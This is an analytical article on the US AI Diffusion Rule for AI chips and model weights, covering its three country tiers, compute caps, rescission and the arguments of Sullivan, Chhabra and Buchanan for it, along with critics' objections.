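# Jake Sullivan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan on the AI Diffusion Rule

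## What the rule did and what part the three officials played

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation covering advanced AI chips and the most powerful AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. The rule sorted the world's countries into three groups, usually called tiers, and set how many chips buyers in each could have and on what conditions. Three officials in Biden's White House argued for it: Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser; Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council; and Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI. Donald Trump's administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it rescinded most of the text in November 2026.

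Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Diffusion Rule left that policy unchanged and added limits on chip sales to most other countries and a control on AI models themselves.

### What makes chips and models controllable

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad. Congress gave the president the power to impose these controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS exercises it. The controls work only if buyers need the item and cannot easily get it elsewhere.

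Advanced AI chips meet that condition. An AI model is a program with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its outputs are almost meaningless until it is trained, which involves feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips running for several months or more. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that supply this computing power, or compute, and factories in Taiwan make them. Under US law, the bureau can require a licence for what a foreign factory produces if the factory relies on certain American technology, software or equipment.

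Weights are harder to contain because they are only a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. Very few people have copies of the best models' weights, because most leading developers keep them private and sell access over the internet. These models are closed-weight, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model. A government can regulate where a company stores or sends private weights, but it can do very little about weights already on the internet.

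BIS had been controlling chips in this way since October 2022, when it began to require a licence for sending advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China. BIS said it was worried that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, faster decisions in the field and mass surveillance. A year later it revised the technical thresholds, brought in more countries and required a licence anywhere in the world for sales to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed state. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI chips. BIS imposed all these controls on the assumption that even a small number of chips could do harm in the wrong hands. The Diffusion Rule dealt with numbers large enough to train a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability), in countries that were mostly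 not adversaries.

### The three tiers

The rule required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip, whatever the destination, but exceptions removed most of the burden for close allies.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In a fact sheet, the White House promised "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18, but the rule did set some conditions. The buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model. It also had to be headquartered in a Tier 1 country, so an Indian firm's Berlin subsidiary did not qualify.

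Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For Tier 3, the rule kept the existing presumption that BIS would refuse a licence.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Poland. The rule gives no number for this group, only the phrase "all other destinations", and published counts range from 120 to about 150. The higher figure is right. The United Nations has 193 members, of which 18 were in Tier 1 (Taiwan is not a member) and 22 in Tier 3, which leaves 153.

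### How many chips

The rule measures compute in total processing performance (TPP) rather than number of chips. TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. BIS evidently set its ceilings for approved data-centre companies with this chip in mind, since dividing each ceiling by 15,825 gives a round number, from 40,000 up to 320,000.

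The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790,000,000 TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. At 15,825 TPP per H100, that equals 49,921 H100s, which appears in the White House fact sheet as "50,000 advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the type of chip in question). The other limits convert to H100s in the same way.

| Limit | TPP in the rule | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
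| Tier 2 country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap after a security agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The rule set its limits in units of compute, so a chip twice as fast counted twice as much toward them, and the number of chips a country could buy would have fallen with each new generation. But the cap applied to chips in place rather than to purchases, so a chip that failed or left the country no longer counted.

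### A Polish buyer's options

A cloud company headquartered in Warsaw, for example, can buy up to 1,700 H100s in a calendar year without a licence. The limit applies to the total it receives under this exemption from all sellers, so it cannot get more by splitting a large order among them. It must buy directly from the exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it is within the limit. These chips do not count against Poland's cap.

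If the company wants 10,000 chips, the seller applies for an ordinary licence and attaches a firm purchase order. The order amounts to 158,250,000 TPP, a fifth of Poland's cap through the end of 2027. BIS presumes approval as long as Poland has room under the cap and refuses further applications once Poland reaches it. The Polish government could double the cap by giving Washington assurances on protecting the technology.

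For anything much larger, the company would apply to become a national validated end user, a data-centre operator that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a set of questions and answers on the rule, mentions checks on ownership, personnel and supply chain, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services. It also gives the example of an imaginary company, "ABC", whose licensed chips each count against the host country's cap until ABC is approved, after which it needs no licences and has its own allowance.

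That allowance is much larger than it looks in the fact sheet, which gave it as 320,000 chips over two years but left out that the rule grants it to each company separately in each country. Several approved companies could each build up to the ceiling in Poland, and any of them could do so again in Romania. The 50,000-chip cap therefore limited only the combined purchases of buyers without approval, not the total compute a Tier 2 country could host. BIS set the approved companies' ceilings about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

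The Warsaw company could also rent computing power from a cloud provider. A provider from the United States or another Tier 1 country could become a universal validated end user, which allowed it to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 with a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power inside Tier 1 and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American providers also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed the equivalent of 70,000 in Poland. This was more than Poland's own cap allowed, but these chips would not have counted towards the cap.

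### The control on weights

The rule required a licence to send closed model weights abroad if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS applied a presumption of refusal to every destination outside Tier 1. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability, reasoning that the two rise together when a model's design stays the same, and it left room for a better measure later.

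At 40% of its top speed, a usual rate in large training runs, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The 1,700 chips of the small-order exemption would need almost five years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. A country's full cap of 50,000, gathered in one place, would need about two months. A country under the cap could therefore still train a model at the threshold, but it would struggle to keep up as frontier training runs grew beyond that size.

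The control had wide exceptions. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could store their own weights in Tier 2 countries if they met security conditions, and customers everywhere could still use the models over the internet. The control exempted open weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would rise whenever someone published a stronger open model. But the rule covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad using chips under US jurisdiction.

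### What the record shows of the three men

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but there is little public evidence of who devised it. The evidence is most direct for Sullivan. The bureau's press release of 13 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), quotes him as national security adviser. He said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, spread American AI abroad, and counter evasion of the existing controls. The statement shows that he endorsed the rule in office and spoke for it, but not that he designed any part of it.

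The same press release quotes the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and two of her officials, but not Chhabra or Buchanan. The rule's account of its origins doesn't name them either. In that account, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the policy came out of a year's work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Buchanan credited the October 2022 chip controls to a small team of Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. His account deserves weight for the 2022 controls because he took part in them, but it doesn't establish who wrote the 2025 rule. Chhabra and Buchanan both held posts through which such a rule would normally pass, so they were probably involved in some way, but which provisions they proposed, drafted or opposed remains unknown.

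BIS's name on the AI Diffusion Rule does not rule out a larger White House role. BIS issued a different chip rule in November 2026 and stated in the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. The January 2025 announcement of the AI Diffusion Rule contains no such statement.

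### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission and told its staff not to enforce it. This did not legally end the rule, though many accounts treat it as if it did. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, notes that Commerce published two versions of the announcement. The web page said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and the PDF said that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO issued the decision on 12 May 2026 at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. It found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and still in effect, and that the refusal to enforce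 it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

By then BIS had already sent a final rule to the White House for review, on 26 February 2026, and withdrawn it about two weeks later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking. The regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and putting a simpler framework in its place.

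The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. That rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule's regulations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission removed the tier exceptions and the control on weights, but left in place an exception for companies that make or develop chips and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips from foreign factories. The new rule also restored the earlier licence requirements for China and other countries of concern, which the Diffusion Rule had merged into its worldwide requirement, and imposed new ones on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand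 and Brazil, all of which had been in Tier 2.

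## Why they thought the lead in computing power was urgent

Sullivan, Chhabra and Buchanan thought that more computing power makes AI more capable, and that AI capable enough to change the military balance might arrive within a few years. They saw China as a rival that would use such AI against the United States. Because China could not yet make enough advanced chips of its own, they concluded that the United States should not supply them. They were more confident in some of these claims than in others, and critics dispute several of them.

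### The compute thesis

In the summer of 2020, before he entered government, Buchanan was a professor at Georgetown University and wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs* titled "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he recalled arguing that computing power mattered more than data, which people were calling the new oil when he wrote the essay. If he was right, the United States had some leverage, because it might be able to stop China from buying chips, even though it could not stop China from collecting data on its own citizens.

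Buchanan had two pieces of evidence, both only months old, which he described in a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. One was a paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and other researchers, several of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next piece of a text. The error followed a power law, meaning every tenfold increase in compute cut it by the same percentage. The exponent was about 0.05, so the cut was about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). This improvement was small, but so regular that developers could predict what a far larger training run would achieve. The other was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in May 2020, which showed him that large investments in compute did produce more capable machines.

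The scaling laws describe errors in predicting text. Nobody can tell from them which skills will appear as the errors shrink, let alone whether an intelligence agency could use those skills. Buchanan admits that when he arrived at the White House in 2021, he could not prove his ideas about compute and national security to anyone. By late 2025, he thought events had confirmed them.

### From "n minus 2" to the largest possible lead

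Sullivan stated the idea in a September 2022 speech, saying of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The following month, BIS issued the first China chip controls.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, an interview from September 2025, Chhabra said the formula replaced a practice called "n minus 2", in which a country keeps its newest technology (generation n) and sells what is two generations old. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to Chhabra, its members did not set out to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. He said "n minus 2" became popular only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no major enemy planning to fight it. Chhabra believes that China is planning for a war with the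 United States, so he sees no reason to keep the practice.

Selling older models also makes less sense for AI chips than for most weapons. An air force cannot make a jet engine that is two generations old perform better by buying more of the same engine, but a buyer can combine old chips to get more computing power. If an old chip runs at a quarter of a new one's speed, a buyer with enough money and electricity can make up much of the difference by buying four times as many.

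Sullivan had another phrase for the policy, "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies with military uses and ordinary trade in the rest. The two phrases are in tension, since a government that wants the largest possible lead will keep finding reasons to control more technologies. In a summer 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, Sullivan acknowledged that large language models had changed his view of which technologies needed strict controls.

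Buchanan calls his own view "always maximalist" and says that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that he himself did not. He told ChinaTalk that if he could do it again, he would probably have controlled high-bandwidth memory earlier. He would also have restricted chips by performance density (computing power per unit of chip area) in 2022, a measure BIS adopted only in 2023. A still tougher option was to claim US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking machines and ban them outright, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese.

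### What China might do with powerful AI

In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of his *New York Times* podcast, Ezra Klein asked Buchanan what would go wrong if China reached AGI first. Buchanan gave a narrow example, that better AI would help a state break into an adversary's networks and analyse the data it took. The United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can look at, so software that picks out the important ones would get more intelligence from the same satellites.

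Anthropic, where Chhabra has headed national security policy since leaving government, has a demonstration based on the breach of the American credit agency Equifax. He said that an AI model could probably repeat that breach for less than fifty cents, and that attempting the same thing worldwide would probably cost under $10,000. These are a company's estimates for a well-known past attack, so they are better evidence of the falling cost of hacking than of what AI could do to a well-defended target.

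Sullivan based his case against China on its conduct. He cited the malware that Chinese hackers had placed in American infrastructure, in an operation known as Volt Typhoon, and what he called probably the largest peacetime military build-up in history. He also recalled that Beijing pressured the National Basketball Association in 2019 after a Houston Rockets manager supported protesters in Hong Kong. He argued that if the whole world ran on Chinese AI, China could penalize speech everywhere.

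The argument also relies on the assumption that Chinese companies would give their AI to the state. Chhabra thinks all resistance from the industry ended when Jack Ma, the founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view, and that the assumption has been safe since then. He said Chinese cloud companies already serve the security agencies and would naturally include AI in those services. Buchanan was less sure, and in late 2025 he still wanted to know how closely Alibaba, Tencent and others worked with the Chinese military.

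Chhabra said chips were the thing to withhold because China has the engineers, the electricity and the money, and lacks only the hardware. He did not expect that to last. He said China usually buys a technology until it can make its own and then pushes out the foreign supplier, and he saw almost no chance of stopping it from doing so with chips. The controls could therefore only delay China by some years. They could be decisive if powerful AI arrives before China can make advanced chips in large numbers. Otherwise, the United States will have given up sales and goodwill for a much smaller gain.

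### How soon the three expected it

In October 2024, Sullivan presented a national security memorandum on AI to officers at the National War College and told them that the speed of AI set it apart from earlier technologies. His example was proteins, whose folded shapes matter for designing drugs. Scientists had worked out about 150,000 of these shapes by 2018, sometimes after years of effort on a single one, and by 2022 the AI company Google DeepMind had released predictions for hundreds of millions.

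But Sullivan also said that experts disagreed unusually widely about what would come next. Some he had met expected exponential progress within the decade, while others thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would. He concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range. On a call with reporters the day before the Diffusion Rule came out, he led with the faster forecasts. According to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025), he said that many leading developers expected AI to surpass humans in fields from physics to electrical engineering "in the very near future". He did not give a forecast of his own.

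On the same call, an unnamed senior official put the US lead over Chinese models at six to 18 months and said that "every minute counts". Axios (2025) also credits the estimate to an unnamed official, so it cannot be attributed to Sullivan, Chhabra or Buchanan.

After leaving office, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility" that a government had to plan for, but that he did not think it certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research and improve very rapidly, and had called people to ask how accurate it was. Some technologists found it entirely credible and others less so.

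Buchanan went further, telling Klein in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems would arrive in the next couple of years, quite likely while Trump was president. He said they would fit the label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term he dislikes. But when he defined AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can, he doubted it would quite arrive within about four years. He expected something close to it, with better-than-human ability in some fields.

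Chhabra gave the shortest argument from forecast to policy. In September 2025 Anthropic expected transformative capabilities within three years, and he advised people to discount that forecast. Even at odds of 60 or 70%, he argued, the consequences for grand strategy were large enough that the United States should not allow a close race. Suppose the controls are certain to do one unit of harm, and a lead is worth something only if transformative AI arrives. The lead then has to be worth about 1.7 units to justify the controls if the odds are 60%, and ten units if they are 10%. Someone who thinks the lead is worth a hundred units will support the controls in both cases, so the size of the stakes matters more to this argument than the exact odds. Chhabra's employer, Anthropic, had an interest in the argument because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for export controls.

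### How the forecasts have fared

The periods covered by the forecasts had not ended by December 2026. Trump's term lasts until January 2029, and Chhabra's three years end in September 2028. The evidence that Buchanan and Chhabra cited in 2025 supported those who expected rapid progress.

In late 2025 Buchanan thought AI was beginning to speed up the development of newer AI systems. His best evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to multiply matrices, a core operation in training AI.

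Buchanan was more cautious about hacking. He told ChinaTalk that in 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which machines played a hacking game against one another but were not nearly as good as the best humans. By 2025 a Google system called Big Sleep had found significant, previously unknown software flaws. Buchanan thought AI still had a long way to go at hacking but was clearly improving.

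As evidence, Chhabra told ChinaTalk that engineers at his own employer used its coding model for about 90% of their tasks. He expected the rest of the economy to take longer, and Buchanan found that the use of AI in ordinary products was still uneven. Buchanan had told Klein to expect this mix of great ability in some fields and patchy use elsewhere, which fell short of his definition of AGI. Of the views Sullivan heard before his 2024 speech, the prediction that AI would plateau had proved the least accurate.

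### Objections

None of this was known when the officials acted, and one complaint was that they and their sympathisers treated a guess as a fact. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Klein of presenting AGI as more certain to arrive soon than it was, though he agreed that it would matter greatly when it came. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects to the race itself, arguing that governments use the pursuit of AGI as an excuse for neglecting what existing AI does to people, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations used their powers to support American companies.

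Sullivan responds to the charge of overconfidence by saying that he planned for a possibility. But he was not consistent about what uncertainty implies. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it made him wary of setting detailed rules for AI at home, yet it did not make him wary of refusing to sell chips. One defense of the difference is that a government that refuses a sale can allow it the next year, but cannot get back chips it has already sold. But a refusal also gives China a lasting reason to build its own chip industry. Chhabra replies that China already had that reason after the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei.

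Buchanan argues instead that one can support the China chip controls without believing in AGI. Officials justified the controls in 2022 by pointing to the use of chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, and he considers that reason enough. Chhabra's account weakens this argument. He told ChinaTalk that language models were already "a big focus" in 2022, and that officials talked about nuclear modelling because people found it easiest to understand. He added that such modelling does not use chips on a scale that export controls would really affect. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that uses of this kind take up 2% of the chips at most. Nuclear modelling may be a good reason not to sell China a particular supercomputer, but withholding hundreds of thousands of chips is justified only if one expects a great deal from AI.

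Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, was troubled that most of the chips China cannot buy would have gone to civilian uses. He thought the purpose of the controls had drifted. Their supporters first wanted to deny China advanced military applications, then the ability to train frontier models, and now simply wanted the United States to have ten times as many AI workers. He asked Sullivan whether an ordinary Chinese person might reasonably conclude that America was trying to take away their AI doctor.

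Sullivan said that harming patients was not the aim of the controls and, he believed, not their likely effect. He also said that under China's doctrine of civil-military fusion, technology companies have close ties to the armed forces, so nobody could enforce a rule that allowed chips for hospitals but not for the army. That explains why the controls are so broad, but it does not show that they spare patients. Chhabra was franker and accepted "some collateral impact" to keep the technology from a military rival.

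Labenz also compared the chip controls to the American oil cutoff of 1941, after which Japan saw its chances shrinking and attacked Pearl Harbor. If chips now matter as much as oil did then, he suggested, China might draw the same conclusion. Sullivan replied that a ban on the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools is much narrower than an oil embargo, and that he had seen no evidence that China had decided to go to war over it. He added that China restricts exports too, and nobody expects the United States to attack in response. He had also noticed that people who fear provoking China often claim, as China does, that the controls do not work.

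This last point did not answer Labenz, who thinks that the controls do work in the short run, and it is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's own case. If China stays calm because it believes it will soon make equally good chips, it may stop being calm once it sees that it cannot. Sullivan's better argument is the lack of evidence for a military response. China has retaliated economically instead, first by restricting exports of the metals gallium and germanium and then, in 2025, by imposing much heavier controls on rare earths. When Klein pressed Buchanan on the same question, he denied that refusing to sell chips amounted to a declaration of war but accepted that the Chinese probably did see it as an attempt to hold them back. He added that he had also flown to Geneva to discuss AI safety with them.

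Buchanan accepts the objection that a lead in compute only gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He compares AI to the tank, which the British and French invented during the First World War and the Germans used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. Sullivan had made the same point in 2024, when he warned that America could have the best team and lose by never putting it on the field.

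They are less clear about how to use the time a lead provides. Buchanan told Klein that he would ideally use it for safety and coordination, perhaps with China, and for "not rushing ahead". By the end of 2025 he was urging the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt new models as fast as they could. He and Sullivan both deny that safety and speed conflict, citing the early railways, where better signals and brakes allowed trains to run faster. The comparison applies to making a system reliable enough to use, but not to holding back a more powerful model until someone understands it. On the unnamed official's estimate, holding one back for a year would have used up between two-thirds and all of the American lead.

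## Why the controls covered most of the world, and the case against that

The rule put Malaysia, India and Switzerland in Tier 2, though Washington had different worries about each. Chinese companies were renting space in Malaysia's new data centres. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, suggested that India's history of non-alignment and Switzerland's neutrality had counted against them. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, US officials believed that none of the Tier 2 governments had yet adopted controls on advanced chips like America's own. A country could therefore face a cap even if nobody suspected it of helping China.

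Biden's officials defended the worldwide rule on four grounds. They wanted to stop chips and rented computing power from reaching China through third countries, to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries, to get security commitments in return for chips, and to keep the world's AI running on American technology. Only the first extends the China chip controls, and the other three would apply even if nobody smuggled chips.

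### Four reasons for a worldwide rule

BIS found that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required. Chinese companies also rented computing power from data centres abroad, which the controls did not reach because no chip went to China. In 2023 BIS extended licensing to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) compares this to whack-a-mole and predicts that controls on Southeast Asia would push the trade on to India, elsewhere in Asia or Latin America. Requiring a licence everywhere was supposed to stop the trade from moving to the next uncontrolled country.

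That explains the licences better than the caps, since BIS could have checked each buyer and approved as many chips as the honest ones wanted. Harithas argues that Washington capped exports because it could not police every data centre and wanted to shrink the surplus from which some chips would leak. Malaysia shows why officials worried. Its data-centre capacity was 100 megawatts in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 3,500 by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 of those megawatts, or 18%.

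A mishap in 2026 showed how much the China chip controls had come to depend on the worldwide licence requirement. Chris McGuire, one of the officials Buchanan credits with the 2022 controls, explained to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Diffusion Rule had deleted the clause covering Chinese-owned companies abroad because a licence requirement for everyone made it redundant. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the new requirement, neither rule applied. Some companies concluded that a Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could legally buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, and BIS issued emergency guidance against this on a Sunday at the end of May. McGuire did not know how many chips had shipped by then. But closing the gap took only the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers that had existed since 2023, without any cap on Malaysia.

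Sullivan gave the second reason on his call with reporters before the rule came out. He said that frontier training capacity must not "get off-shored, like chips and batteries" (quoted in Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*). The government had already spent heavily to bring those two industries home. The comparison is imperfect, because the rule let companies build as much as they liked in Norway or Japan. Harithas expected Australia to gain more than any other ally, partly by taking projects meant for Southeast Asia. Sullivan was evidently less concerned about American jobs than about which governments would have the largest clusters on their soil.

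The third reason had a precedent in G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes how, after months of negotiation, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner in exchange for access to Nvidia chips. US officials liked the result but could not repeat the process for every company in every country. The validated end user programme offered the same bargain on standard terms.

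The fourth reason was commercial as well as strategic. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Harithas thought the rule would achieve this by making American cloud companies the easiest source of computing power in Tier 2. Customers who had moved their data there, trained their staff and written software for Nvidia's chips would find it expensive to leave. This reason conflicts with the other three, since every cap, condition and delay makes American technology harder to buy.

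### What Sullivan would have sold to the Gulf

When Trump visited the Middle East in May 2025, American companies announced large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. That summer Labenz asked Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution whether he would have supported them. Sullivan said he wanted the world to use American chips and AI, which meant selling them and building data centres in many places, including the Gulf. He also wanted strict security to prevent diversion, hacking and theft by insiders, and a limit on the number of chips, however good the security was.

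He argued for the limit because America had long relied on the Middle East for oil and should not come to rely on it, or on any other region, for compute. He wanted "the lion's share" of American companies' new computing power built at home. He would not have refused the Gulf states over their record on democracy and human rights, since applying that standard consistently would mean cutting ties with a great many countries.

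Labenz also worried that someone might use a 5-gigawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia to set off runaway self-improvement in AI, beyond the reach of American law. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that leading training runs should not happen in the Gulf. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 5 gigawatts would power about 3.6 million H100s. That is about 11 times the number the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved Gulf company in one country by 2027.

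The analogy with oil is only partly convincing. A host government could seize a data centre or cut off its power, but the chips inside become outdated within a few years and the replacements come from American companies, so each country would depend on the other. Sullivan's limit also works only if the United States can supply enough electricity for the data centres it keeps, as he said himself. Carnegie's analysts had written in January that the rule made sense only alongside reforms to energy policy and construction permits.

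### Why model weights had a control of their own

Limits on chips slow a rival's training, but a Chinese company that obtained the weights of the best American model could skip that training. It would still need some chips to run the model, and a great many to serve millions of users, so a theft would eliminate the American lead in training but not all of the lead in compute. BIS thought the risk of evasion through foreign subsidiaries was even greater for weights than for chips, because a subsidiary could instantly send a copy anywhere.

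The Bureau of Industry and Security also feared a danger unrelated to China's army, such as a model trained on chemical or biological data that could help a non-expert make a weapon. The control was a precaution, since no model met its threshold in January 2025.

Open weights pose the same danger, but the rule exempted them. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* attributes this to the government's assessment, at that time, of their risks and benefits. A licence requirement could also have done little about weights already on the internet. Oddly, though, a Tier 2 developer who had trained a powerful model on American chips needed a licence to send it to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for everyone, including China. Harithas thought this gave developers an incentive to publish, but that a Tier 2 developer would probably have to rent the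 computing power, and a cloud company might refuse the job because it could not be sure before training began that the developer would release the weights.

### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export powers against an American model for the first time, though it was not enforcing this control. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer to comply.

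Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said researchers at Amazon had found it. Anthropic thought the response was disproportionate because the method had turned up only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

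Biden's control set a published threshold for all developers and did not restrict online use. The 2026 order was a private letter to one company that restricted the use of two named models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of such models normally stay on servers in the United States, while users abroad access the models remotely. The Biden rule would have let a company in an allied country such as Canada hold controlled weights if it met the security conditions, whereas in June 2026 Canadians could not use Fable.

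The law is unclear on whether access to a model counts as an export. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in America can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly, because a user sees only answers, not the weights or code. The best counterargument is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the original code. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

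The episode supports the Biden officials' expectation that some models would become too sensitive to share freely. It gives little support to their particular control, which would not have addressed a jailbreak by someone using the model online, and it is irrelevant to chip caps for Malaysia. In the interview with Schneider, McGuire argued more broadly that governments are slow to work out good rules for powerful models, so a country with a long lead can take its time, while one in a close race will improvise.

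### What the opponents said, and the replies

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it came out. Its vice-president Ned Finkle called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The White House could answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to its ten months of talks with industry, Congress and foreign governments. But the Information Technology Industry Council had asked for a draft that companies could comment on before it became law, and BIS issued the rule first and took comments afterwards. Finkle's point about gaming computers was weaker, because BIS kept an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

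Microsoft had less reason to complain about its own treatment, since it was the kind of company that could become a universal validated end user, but it still objected that the rule went beyond what security required. Carnegie's analysts broadly supported the rule, but they too thought one provision, the limit of 7% of a provider's computing power in any one Tier 2 country, did little for national security given the other conditions. Sullivan's remarks on the Gulf suggest a reply, though he was not answering Microsoft. He wanted a ceiling even where security was good, because he also feared dependence. Defending the ceiling this way means conceding Microsoft's point that security alone did not require it.

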